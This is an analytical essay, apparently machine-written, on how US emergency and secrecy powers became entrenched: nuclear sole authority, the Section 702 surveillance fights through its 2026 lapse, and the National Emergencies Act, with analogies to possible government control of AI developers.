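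Truman gave no written approval for the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, approved the order, and a 1943 agreement also required Britain's consent. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, Groves reported that another bomb could be ready in about a week. General Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, replied that Groves was not to release it "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, a primer on the history website The President and the Bomb, treats Marshall's reply as the most plausible origin of the president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons.

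Wellerstein, interviewed by Thomas (2026) in *Q&A*, goes further, arguing that Truman understood only after the attack that Hiroshima was a city and did not know a second bomb was coming. If so, Truman was taking control of the weapon from officers who had just surprised him. Most historians assume that Truman saw the strike order, but Wellerstein has found no contemporary evidence that he did. He acknowledges that he is interpreting an incomplete record.

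The Atomic Energy Act then helped Truman by leaving finished bombs with the civilian commission, so the military could not use them unless they were handed over. He never let the armed forces hold more than nine complete weapons. But The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* rightly stresses that the Act covers custody and contains nothing about use. In May 1948 Kenneth Royall, Secretary of the Army and one of the lawyers who had drafted the May–Johnson bill, asked whether the Joint Chiefs of Staff might use atomic weapons on their own initiative. The State Department replied that the question had never officially come before it. That September the National Security Council left the decision to "the Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required". In 1950 the White House announced that "by law" only the president could authorise use, but no such law existed.

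Other checks on the president ended at about the same time. Britain's veto had been reduced to a right to be consulted by early 1946, and that right ended in 1948. Under Eisenhower, civilian custody of the weapons gave way to military custody as designs changed and officials feared a sudden attack. By January 1961 the military held about 90 per cent of more than 18,000 weapons. Truman's rule remained in force that only the president could order their use.

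Today, the president needs no one's agreement to order a nuclear launch, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. Truman introduced presidential control to slow the military down. Speed cannot have been the original reason, because in August 1945 the next bomb was a week away. It is the usual justification now because Russian missiles could arrive in about thirty minutes, which might leave the president less than ten to decide.

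The legal justification has changed as well. The Congressional Research Service now describes the president's power over nuclear weapons as inherent in the constitutional role of commander-in-chief. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) attributes that view to some people and adds that the power also reflects statutes, including the 1946 provision on custody. Congress can limit the power if it comes from statute or custom, but an ordinary law might not be enough if it comes from the Constitution. Members introduced bills in 2025 to restrict the first use of nuclear weapons. A president could issue a directive requiring a second official's consent, but the next president could cancel it. Voters still choose who holds the power, so this arrangement falls short of lock-in, though it is probably the closest thing to it in this case.

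### Wills's argument and the objections

Garry Wills, an American historian, argued in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the bomb changed the whole presidency. He regarded the Manhattan Project as "the seed of all the growing powers that followed". In his account, a president's power to destroy whole nations made other claims to power seem small, and protecting the weapon required bases, clearances, intelligence agencies and secrecy. Paul Boyer, a historian of American nuclear culture, reviewed the book in The American Scholar (*The Imbalance of Power*) and quoted Wills's conclusion that decades of emergency powers have "made the abnormal normal". Wills describes the same ratchet as Higgs but attributes it to a single cause, the bomb.

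Westbrook (2010), in *Arming the president*, objects that Wills's chronology is wrong. The Pentagon opened in 1943, two years before Hiroshima, and the military and industry had formed their wartime alliance before anyone tested an atomic bomb. Westbrook, also a historian, thinks the security state grew out of a much broader idea of American interests that policymakers adopted in the early 1940s. He cites NSC-68, a secret 1950 strategy paper, which claimed that the country would face the problem of world order "even if there were no Soviet Union". He also points out that Wills offers no evidence for a central claim, that Truman sent troops to Korea without Congress's approval to protect his freedom to use the bomb. Boyer is more sympathetic but notes that the growth of federal regulatory agencies had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

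Westbrook's argument is more convincing. Even the president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons, which should be Wills's best example, did not follow from the technology. The Soviet Union had the same weapon but gave the decision to a committee, the Politburo. Wills also wrongly believed that the 1946 Act granted the power to the president. A weaker version of his thesis still holds, since Westbrook accepts that the Manhattan Project was a proving ground for tight secrecy and wilful executive authority. Perkovich (2010), in *Book Review*, adds that since the Cold War ended, the United States could deter attacks without leaving nuclear weapons solely to the executive. On that view, the bomb does not require the arrangement, which persists because nobody has changed it.

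### What Congress reversed

The state monopoly on civilian atomic energy lasted eight years. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and own reactors under licence, though the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. Hardly anyone had stood to profit from ending the monopoly in 1946, but by 1954 manufacturers and power companies wanted to enter the business, and several allied countries were developing reactors of their own.

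Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, after years of complaints that the same agency promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. It divided the work between a new regulator and a research agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy. The weapons laboratories went to the research agency and carried on much as before. In 1977 Congress also closed the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had supervised the commission since 1946 and had usually been its ally. This ended a close partnership, but it also split up the legislators who knew most about the subject. The government kept its underlying powers, which passed to other bodies.

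The restricted data category survived every reorganisation. The 1954 Act kept the offences and created a second category for information that mainly concerns military use. But the range of information the government keeps secret has shrunk. Officials had intended never to declassify implosion, the method of detonation in the Nagasaki bomb. They released it in 1951 because prosecutors wanted to use it as evidence against Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who were on trial for spying. So the executive can declassify a subject quickly when that suits it, but outsiders have no comparable way to force it to.

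### *United States v. The Progressive*

In 1979 the government tried to use the law against Howard Morland, a journalist who had explained how a hydrogen bomb works in an article for The Progressive, a small political magazine. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* recounts that he had no security clearance or access to restricted data, and had worked out the design from unclassified sources and interviews. But if information is born secret, it makes no difference how he obtained it. The government went to court in March, and a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine from publishing the article.

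The order held for about six months. Other people then published similar information, the government dropped the case, and the article appeared that November. Because the courts dismissed the case as moot, no higher court decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's own reasoning secret. By suing, the government had drawn attention to the design it wanted to hide and suggested that Morland had got much of it right. The magazine won no ruling that would protect the next author, and the statute remained unchanged.

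### How far the comparison with AI holds

Much of the 1946 settlement depended on physical facts that do not apply to AI. Enriching uranium took enormous plants, which the government had built and could guard, whereas a trained AI model is a file that someone can copy. The nearest equivalent to fissile material is probably the specialised chips used in large numbers to train frontier models, but private companies own most of them and also use them for ordinary business. In 1946 Congress mostly transferred property from the Army to a commission. To do the same with AI, it would have to take, and pay for, valuable assets owned by some of the largest companies in the world.

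AI also has customers already. Atomic energy had none in 1946, which is one reason the state monopoly met so little commercial resistance, and the policy softened once an industry existed. Having customers makes a total state monopoly over AI less likely, but it gives less protection against narrower controls. If a government took control of only the most capable models and left the rest on sale, most customers would keep what they were used to and have little reason to object.

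The secrecy law would be easier to adapt to AI, because it never depended on scarce material. Congress could define dangerous AI information as broadly as it defined restricted data, which would cover university researchers and independent programmers as well as government contractors. Enforcing the law would be harder than it was in 1979, since so many people already know how to build these systems. Secrecy could also interfere with safety. During the war, workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant reportedly learned of the risk of an accidental chain reaction in their solutions only because a visiting Los Alamos scientist broke the rules on compartmentalisation. Later measurements suggested that the original equipment would have been safe, but nobody at the plant could have been sure of that. If tests of AI models were classified, outside engineers could likewise be unaware of a fault that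 the testers had found.

Sole authority may be an even more relevant precedent, because it needed no statute. A president who distrusted both the generals and the AI companies might reserve decisions about the most dangerous systems for himself, and many people would welcome that as a restraint. Officials could later find new reasons to keep the arrangement, as they did with missiles. Proposals for an AI "Manhattan Project" are named after the wartime programme, but the powers that lasted longest took shape between August 1945 and September 1948, after the United States had built and dropped the bombs.

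## Surveillance after 11 September 2001: agencies, telephone companies and repeated renewal

In October 2001, three weeks after al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect some Americans' international calls and emails, and telephone records in bulk, without the court orders that a 1978 law required. Congress later wrote much of the programme into statute and shielded the telephone companies that had helped from lawsuits. The bulk collection of telephone records ended in 2015. Section 702, the power to collect foreigners' messages from American companies, lapsed in June 2026, but the agencies were still using it in early December.

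### The Church Committee and the 1978 Act

The 1978 law was partly a response to a wartime measure that had continued long after the war ended. Military censors had read international telegrams during the Second World War, and in August 1945 the Army asked the three main telegraph companies, including RCA, to keep supplying copies. The companies worried that this was illegal. In 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured them that the Truman administration would not prosecute, and they kept supplying copies until May 1975. No statute authorized the arrangement, so it had no expiry date, and hardly anyone in Congress knew about it.

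In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church of Idaho investigated this arrangement, code-named Shamrock, and other domestic spying. It found that the CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters and that FBI headquarters held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. The FBI had also bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and tried to ruin him. Presidents of both parties had used the agencies to gather political information.

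Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the government must generally show a judge probable cause to believe that its target is a foreign power or a foreign power's agent. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears the government's applications in secret, with no other party present. In its first two decades, it almost never refused one.

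The Act made this procedure and the ordinary criminal wiretap law the only lawful routes to electronic surveillance inside the country. In an emergency, the Attorney General could approve surveillance at once and go to the court within 24 hours. After a declaration of war, the president could authorize surveillance without the court for fifteen days, which would give Congress time to consider changing the law.

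### Stellar Wind

Bush relied on neither provision. On 4 October 2001 he signed the first authorisation for the programme later known as Stellar Wind. The NSA collected the contents of calls and emails when it believed that one party was abroad and one party was linked to terrorism. It also collected bulk records of who had telephoned or emailed whom and when. Officials thought that preparing a court application for each target would take too long. The Justice Department's first legal opinions, all written by the lawyer John Yoo, relied mainly on the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief.

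Each authorisation lasted about 45 days. Before every renewal, intelligence analysts wrote a new assessment of the terrorist threat, the Attorney General certified that the programme was lawful, and the president signed. He did so more than forty times. On paper, this was a far stricter time limit than most emergency laws contain. But the president decided whether to end his own power, and the analysts who assessed the threat worked for him.

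The most serious check on the programme came from inside the government. In March 2004 new lawyers at the Justice Department concluded that part of it had no legal basis, and the department refused to certify it. Bush renewed it anyway, with his White House counsel's signature in place of the Attorney General's. He gave way only after the acting Attorney General, James Comey, the FBI director, Robert Mueller, and several others prepared to resign. The NSA then stopped collecting internet records in bulk. The threatened resignations had forced officials to seek a judge's approval, and the collection resumed in July, when the surveillance court allowed it under a different part of FISA.

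The New York Times revealed part of Stellar Wind in December 2005. In 2009 the inspectors general of five agencies reported that information from the programme had helped in some cases but had generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. They also found that too few working-level CIA officers knew about the programme for the agency to make full use of it. Szilard had made a similar complaint about compartmentalisation in the Manhattan Project.

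### From presidential order to statute

Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which openly widened many surveillance powers, on 26 October 2001. Sixteen of its provisions were to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent. One of the two that kept an expiry date was Section 215, which let the surveillance court order a business to hand over "any tangible things" for a terrorism investigation. In May 2006 the court secretly accepted that this covered the records of practically every telephone call in the country, because some of them might later prove relevant. Most people who read the section probably imagined narrower requests, such as for one suspect's car-hire receipts. The court's interpretation allowed the telephone-records part of Stellar Wind to continue under orders that lasted about 90 days each, which its judges approved more than thirty times.

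The administration took longer to find a legal basis for collecting the contents of messages. One judge approved a version of this collection in January 2007, but another read the law more strictly that spring, and the administration asked Congress to change it. The Protect America Act of August 2007 was a six-month stopgap. The FISA Amendments Act of July 2008 replaced it and created Section 702.

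Under Section 702, judges no longer approve each target. Once a year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, send the court a certification containing their procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching what they collect. The court approves it or orders corrections. The agencies then select targets, who must be foreigners believed to be outside the United States, and order American companies to hand over the targets' communications. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. If a target emails a woman in Ohio, the agencies may keep her side of the exchange, and the FBI can later search the collection for her name without a warrant.

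Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) describes the 2008 law as retroactively legalising the wiretapping programme. That is largely fair, though Section 702 also brought a yearly court review, reports to Congress and an expiry date, none of which Stellar Wind had. But it allowed surveillance for any foreign intelligence purpose, whereas Bush had justified Stellar Wind as a defence against terrorism.

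### Immunity for the telephone companies

In January 2006 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued AT&T on behalf of the company's customers in *Hepting v. AT&T*. The foundation's main witness was Mark Klein, a retired technician, who described a secret room in San Francisco that received a copy of the internet traffic on AT&T's cables. The government asked the court to dismiss the case to protect state secrets, but the judge refused in July 2006. Customers brought dozens of similar suits against AT&T and other companies.

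Federal law entitles customers to at least $1,000 each in damages if a company unlawfully discloses their records, so ten million successful claims would have cost the companies at least $10 billion. The 2008 Act removed that risk by requiring courts to dismiss a suit if the Attorney General certified that the company had helped with a counterterrorism programme that the president authorised between September 2001 and January 2007, and that the government had told the company in writing that the programme was lawful. The judge dismissed *Hepting* and the related cases in June 2009. An appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012.

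The Senate Intelligence Committee had argued that without such protection, companies might refuse even lawful requests in future. This was a reasonable concern. In October 2001 a telephone company could not check a classified claim about the next attack, and its lawyers had a letter saying the president had approved the request. If the courts had later bankrupted the company for complying, others would have hesitated in the next crisis, even over legal and urgent requests.

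The law already protected companies that acted on a court order, or on the Attorney General's written certification that no order was needed and that the request met every statutory requirement. The new immunity mattered for companies that might have acted without a valid order or certification. It gave no benefit to companies that had refused to help. Joseph Nacchio, the former head of Qwest, said through his lawyer that the company had turned down the NSA's request for customer records because he thought it illegal. Refusing gave Qwest no advantage over its rivals. In a later emergency, a company's lawyer could reasonably conclude that helping the government was safe even if the request turned out to be unlawful. An AI developer that received a similar letter asking for its users' conversations or for unrestricted access to its models would have this precedent to consider.

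When Congress stopped patent owners from suing the Navy's suppliers in 1918, it let them claim payment from the United States instead. It gave AT&T's customers no such substitute when it granted the company immunity. They could still sue the government, but the main cases failed because the evidence was secret or because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had intercepted their own communications. By ending the lawsuits against the companies, immunity also removed one way to find out what the government had done.

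Companies that receive an order under Section 702 must obey it. The government pays them for their help, and customers cannot sue them for complying. Yahoo had resisted orders under the 2007 law and lost, after the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day.

### What the oversight board found in 2014

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents that revealed the bulk collection of telephone records and much about how the agencies used Section 702. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member agency that Congress created after the 9/11 Commission recommended one, investigated both programmes and reached very different conclusions about them.

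In January 2014 the board reported on the telephone records, which showed numbers, times and durations but not what people said. Analysts could start from a suspicious number and trace its contacts, those people's contacts, and their contacts in turn. If each person had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single starting number would lead to about a million others. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack in the United States. The board concluded by three votes to two that Section 215 did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it.

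The board was much more favourable about Section 702 that July, finding the core of the programme lawful and valuable. In about thirty of the cases it reviewed, Section 702 had given the government its first lead to unknown terrorists or plots, and the programme had contributed to well over a hundred arrests. Most of the cases concerned plots in other countries. But the board thought the programme came close to the limit of what the Constitution allows, because it collected an unknown and possibly large number of Americans' messages and the FBI searched through them.

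The reports are unusually good evidence because the board's members came from both parties, held security clearances and examined individual cases. But the board still relied on the agencies to choose and describe most of the successes.

### FBI searches for Americans' data

The searches that had worried the board became the main subject of dispute. According to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, FBI staff made more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022. The people they searched for included Black Lives Matter protesters, people involved in the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, journalists and members of Congress. Staff did not need to target Americans for surveillance to run these searches, because the messages were already in the database.

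The official counts have since fallen greatly. The figures for 2022, 2024 and 2025 come from *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, and the other two from the intelligence director's annual reports.

| Year | FBI searches for Americans' data | Main changes in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | FBI begins to tighten its own procedures |
| 2022 | 119,383 | First full year of the tighter procedures |
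| 2023 | 57,094 | |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Congress writes approval procedures into law in April |
| 2025 | 7,413 | |

The largest fall in searches, 96 per cent, came before Congress acted. Until 2021 the FBI's computer system searched Section 702 data by default, so an agent looking up a name could search it without meaning to. The FBI changed that setting and required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. The 2021 figure was also unusually high, because one investigation into foreign hacking accounted for nearly two million searches under the FBI's earlier method of counting. The 2024 law probably helped, and it made the approval procedures harder for a future director to abandon. The intelligence director's report described the 2025 figure as having "slightly increased", although it rose by 34 per cent.

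These counts include only the searches that the FBI logged. Goitein (2026), a Brennan Center lawyer, told Congress in January that the FBI did not track all its searches and that the true number could be much higher. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes press reports that the surveillance court, in a secret ruling, criticised the agencies for using filtering tools to pick out particular people's messages without recording this as a search. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, says that more than 99 per cent of its searches follow the rules, but that figure would be less reassuring if it left out some searches. Unlogged searches seem unlikely to account for the whole fall from nearly three million, but they could easily affect whether the number is 5,000 or 50,000.

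Critics want the FBI to get a warrant before searching for an American's messages. *Section 702*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the government needs no warrant to read information it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI can read a suspect's tax returns without one. The surveillance court has agreed several times. But a federal appeals court treated such a search as a separate constitutional question in 2019, and a judge in Brooklyn later ruled that the FBI's searches for one man's messages had been unconstitutional. The tax comparison also leaves out how the government got the information. People knowingly send their tax returns to the government, whereas the woman in Ohio thought she was writing to a friend.

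### Why one programme ended and the other lasted

Disclosure cannot by itself explain the difference, because Snowden revealed both programmes in the same week, but it was probably necessary for ending bulk telephone collection. For seven years, nobody outside the government could contest its reading of Section 215 because that reading was secret. An appeals court rejected it less than two years after the leak. Congress banned bulk collection in the USA Freedom Act of June 2015, and the collection stopped in November. Section 702 was less vulnerable to exposure because Congress had debated it in public and its text described fairly well what the NSA was doing.

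The telephone programme was also much easier to give up. The 2015 law let the NSA request records of particular numbers from the companies instead of holding everyone's. The agency found even this replacement so little use that it suspended it in early 2019, and Section 215's wider powers expired in March 2020. Posner and Vermeule could fairly cite this as an example of officials giving up a power they no longer wanted.

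Section 702 has far more support inside the government. Axios' *House rejects last-ditch FISA extension ahead of Friday deadline* (2026) reports that it provides information for more than half of the president's daily intelligence briefing. That figure shows how much the agencies rely on it, but not how much they could have learned by other means. The NSA, the CIA and the FBI all use the collection, and the leaders of both congressional intelligence committees have generally defended it. A fact sheet by Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, records that 147 House Democrats (71 per cent) voted to renew it in 2024.

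It is hard to separate how useful Section 702 is from how much agencies have come to depend on it. An agency that has built its work around a source for eighteen years will find that source indispensable, as Higgs would expect, but it may also have relied on the source because it is very good. The evidence for collecting foreigners' messages is strong enough that most critics accept the practice. The evidence for searching those messages for information about Americans without a warrant is weaker, and in 2023 a majority of the oversight board recommended requiring the surveillance court's approval for such searches. Defenders of Section 702 have often cited the value of the whole programme to resist changes to these searches.

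### The lapse of 2026

The renewals had been getting harder. The Senate extended Section 702 for five years in 2012 by 73 votes to 23, for six years in 2018 by 65 to 34, and for only two years in 2024 by 60 to 34. This political history looks more like the opposite of the toy model of lock-in, in which a power becomes safer each time it survives a vote.

The 2024 law was due to expire on 20 April 2026. House leaders lost votes on a five-year renewal and then on the 18-month renewal that President Trump had demanded (McDaniel, *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days*, 2026). Congress extended the deadline to 30 April. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191 (Bloomberg Government, *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries*, 2026). The bill included prison terms for deliberate misuse but no warrant requirement. It had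 no chance in the Senate because House Republicans had attached a ban on a government digital currency. The next day the House voted 261 to 111 for another short extension, to 12 June (Michigan Public, *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*, 2026).

In exchange, senators had obtained a promise to release a secret surveillance court opinion. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) says the deal would guarantee its release within 15 days, but the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee had in fact asked the administration for it in a letter. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government had apparently not published the court's order by late June. It still had not done so by early December.

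Trump then named Bill Pulte, a housing finance official with no national security experience, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Democratic leaders said Pulte had shown he was willing to search government databases for damaging material on Trump's opponents. They refused to support an extension while he held the post, and also demanded significant reforms. A Senate motion to take up the House's renewal failed by 47 votes to 52 on 5 June. Peller, Pecorin and Hutzler (2026) reported in *House and Senate fail to pass short-term extension of FISA* that a three-week extension, which needed a two-thirds majority, failed in the House by 198 votes to 218 on 11 June. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June. Critics had argued for almost two decades that the law relied too much on trust in officials, but the appointment of one official whom Democrats distrusted did more to stop its renewal than those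 arguments had.

Collection nevertheless continued. Under the transition rules of the 2008 Act, orders already in force last until they expire, and the surveillance court had approved a new one-year certification in March. The agencies can therefore keep collecting until 17 March 2027, nine months after the lapse. Companies must still comply and still have immunity, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. In 2008 the court enforced orders under the Protect America Act after that law had expired. Jay Clayton, whom the Senate later confirmed as Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He warned that companies might yet refuse to cooperate. A transition period is sensible for a power in daily use, but it also meant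 that legislators could let the law lapse without soon facing the consequences, and those who wanted the surveillance to stop had to wait.

If Congress does nothing before March, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target, as it did under the original 1978 Act. The court issues at most a few thousand such orders a year, so most of the roughly 350,000 targets would not be covered. On 6 June two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, to have officials draft an executive order "if necessary" to authorise surveillance that would fill the gap. FISA leaves much interception outside the United States to the president, so an order limited to that could be lawful. If the order authorised collection from companies inside the country without the court's approval, it would repeat the central legal claim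 of Stellar Wind, and the companies would again have to decide whether a president's letter was enough authority to comply.

Democrats won control of the next Congress in the November 2026 elections, and it is more likely than the current one to require warrants. The Attorney General, the CIA director and Clayton have asked the current Congress to renew the law before January. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees also want an early renewal. Supporters hope to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Congress used that bill in December 2023 to extend the law by four months. More than two dozen groups oppose this approach because members would get no separate vote on warrants. In a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party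 and US Public*, the groups add that AI is making it cheaper for the government to analyse Americans' data. By 4 December Congress had not settled the matter.

### The oversight board loses its quorum

The board that examined both programmes in 2014 has been weakened since January 2025, when Trump removed its Democratic members. Those removals and the planned departure of its chair left only one member, the Republican Beth Williams, and the board needs three for a quorum. According to The Record, the board could then neither open nor close projects, though its staff could continue work it had already approved.

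Two of the removed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025 a federal judge ruled that Trump could not dismiss them without cause and ordered the government to treat them as members. The government appealed, and an appeals court panel heard argument in November 2026 (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). Under the judge's order Felten could serve until January 2026 at the latest, so a victory could return only LeBlanc, and he and Williams would still be one short of a quorum.

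The FBI has also lost an internal check on its surveillance. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reports that Patel closed an office, set up in 2020, that looked for misuse. The intelligence committees and the surveillance court still review Section 702, but mostly in secret. The two 2014 reports had given the public and most of Congress an assessment by people who had seen the classified evidence but did not work for the agencies that wanted the power.

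## The US National Emergencies Act: why a law meant to end emergencies did not

In 1976 Congress passed the National Emergencies Act because presidents had kept emergency powers for decades after the crises that justified them. In June 2026, 47 declared emergencies were clearly in force, and the oldest dated from 1979. The Act lets a president renew an emergency every year on his own authority. Since the 1980s, Congress has needed two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency the president wants to keep.

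### The Senate inquiry of 1973

In January 1973 the Senate set up a special committee on emergency powers, led jointly by Frank Church, a Democrat, and Charles Mathias, a Republican. It found that the country had been in a declared state of emergency since March 1933. Four declarations were still in force: Roosevelt's over the bank failures of 1933, Truman's over the Korean War in 1950, and two by Nixon, over a postal strike in 1970 and the balance of payments in 1971. About 470 provisions of federal law gave the president extra powers in an emergency, including powers to seize property, control transport and communications, and restrict travel.

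Presidents had used the old declarations for purposes that had little to do with the original crises. In 1963, for example, the Kennedy administration froze Cuban assets under Truman's Korean War declaration.

### What the Act requires

In September 1978, two years after President Ford signed it, the Act ended the powers that flowed from the four old emergencies. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) describes the procedure the Act set up for new ones. The president sends Congress a proclamation, publishes it, and names the statutes he intends to use. The emergency ends after a year unless he publishes a notice continuing it. Every six months, each house must meet to consider a vote on ending it. Under the original Act, Congress could also end an emergency at any time by a concurrent resolution, which both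 houses pass by simple majority without sending it to the president.

The Act doesn't define an emergency or grant any emergency powers. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains that those powers come from other laws, which cover subjects as minor as dumping garbage at sea. More than a hundred such powers become available when a president declares an emergency.

The yearly deadline is weaker than the sunset clause in Section 702, because the president can renew an emergency without Congress. Bush's 45-day renewals of Stellar Wind had the same weakness. The renewal notices are also brief. In September 2024 President Biden continued the emergency that Bush had declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The reason he gave, in a notice reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*, was that "the terrorist threat continues".

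### *INS v. Chadha* and the two-thirds majority

Congress lost its main means of ending emergencies, the legislative veto, because of an immigration case. In December 1975 the House voted to overturn an official decision that let Jagdish Chadha, a former student from Kenya, stay in the United States. Many statutes allowed such votes. In June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that the House had in effect made law on its own. The Constitution requires both houses to pass a law and the president to have the chance to veto it.

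A concurrent resolution passes both houses but does not go to the president, so it meets the first requirement but not the second. In 1985 Congress therefore amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. If every member votes, ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, up from 51 and 218. The president can keep an emergency in force with the support of 34 senators or 146 representatives.

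*Chadha* is only part of the explanation. The Act required each house to consider ending an emergency twice a year, but neither voted on doing so until 2019. The Act attached no consequence to neglecting this duty, and in 1987 a federal appeals court upheld Reagan's emergency over Nicaragua even though Congress had not met to consider ending it. The Act does help a determined minority by setting deadlines for committees and floor votes, so that leaders cannot ignore a resolution. But each house controls its own rules, and in March 2025 the House decided that the remaining days of its session would not count as calendar days for resolutions against the emergencies behind Trump's tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, so the deadlines never arrived.

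### The border emergency of 2019

In early 2019 Congress gave President Trump $1.375 billion for barriers on the Mexican border instead of the $5.7 billion he had asked for. He declared a national emergency on 15 February, which let the Pentagon move $3.6 billion from military construction projects to the wall. In effect, he used the declaration to reverse a spending decision Congress had just made.

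The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and on 14 March the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, with twelve Republicans in favour. Trump vetoed the resolution the next day. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of two-thirds of those voting. Congress tried again that autumn. The Senate passed a second resolution by 54 to 41 and the House by 236 to 174. Trump vetoed it, and the Senate voted 53 to 36 to override him, again short of two-thirds.

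Under the 1976 text, the emergency would have ended on 14 March, after 27 days. Some of the Republicans who voted against Trump might have hesitated if their votes had been decisive, but the Senate vote would still have passed without eight of them. Instead, the emergency lasted until President Biden ended it on his first day in office. Trump declared it again on his first day back, in January 2025.

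### How long emergencies last

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. Of these, 47 were clearly in force on that date, and the status of six recent ones is unclear because the list shows neither a renewal nor an end. Twenty-four of the 47 were more than ten years old. The oldest had been in force for 46 years, since President Carter declared it on 14 November 1979 during the Iranian hostage crisis.

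Presidents ended 32 of the other 38, and five appear to have lapsed because nobody renewed them. Congress ended only one, the Covid emergency, in April 2023, through a resolution that President Biden signed. Even a missed renewal deadline may change little. A second Iranian emergency technically lapsed in 2018 because its renewal came two months late, but presidents have kept renewing it.

Some emergencies have outlived the measures they were meant to support. President Obama ended the substantive provisions of an emergency concerning Iraq in 2014 but left the declaration in place, and President Trump renewed it in May 2026. However, most of the 47 emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments, criminals or armed groups that few legislators want to lift. Posner and Vermeule could reasonably say that Congress leaves these emergencies alone because it agrees with them.

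The list also includes emergencies that ended, not only those that lasted, so it allows a rough version of the test needed in the argument over the ratchet. For each age band, the table compares the number of emergencies that ended with the total time all emergencies spent in that band. It leaves out the six unclear cases and counts the four that presidents neither renewed nor formally ended as having lapsed after a year.

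| Age of the emergency | Endings | Combined years in force | Endings per year in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 23 | about 320 | 7% |
| 5 to 10 years | 5 | about 200 | 2.5% |
| Over 10 years | 10 | about 340 | 3% |

An emergency is much less likely to end once it has passed its fifth year. Higgs would expect this, but it could also be because some emergencies are short by nature, such as the one Bush declared after Hurricane Katrina, which lasted eight weeks. A few of the early endings were only administrative. In November 1994, for example, President Clinton ended two emergencies over weapons proliferation by folding them into a third, which is still in force.

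After the fifth year, the rate at which emergencies end seems to level off instead of approaching zero, which fits persistence rather than lock-in. At 3 per cent a year, half of the emergencies that reach their tenth year would last roughly another 23 years. But only fifteen emergencies ended after their fifth year, so the rate could easily be falling slowly without this showing in the figures.

### Powers over AI firms that need a declaration

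The most important powers that a declaration makes available come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The act lets a president respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad by blocking or regulating transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. For example, a president could forbid an American AI developer to sell access to its models in a particular country, or freeze a foreign investor's shares in the company. The act gives a president much less control over a developer's purely domestic business. It also exempts the exchange of information, and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block Trump's restrictions on TikTok.

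A president might be able to respond to an AI threat without declaring a new emergency, because President Obama declared one over foreign cyberattacks in 2015 and later presidents have extended it. In January 2021 Trump used it to order rules that would make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. Biden's 2023 order on AI used the same emergency to ask for reports when foreigners trained large models on American cloud services. Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025 but kept the emergency. A threat that started with an American company's software would fit the cyber emergency less well, though lawyers could point to foreign users or copies of the model abroad.

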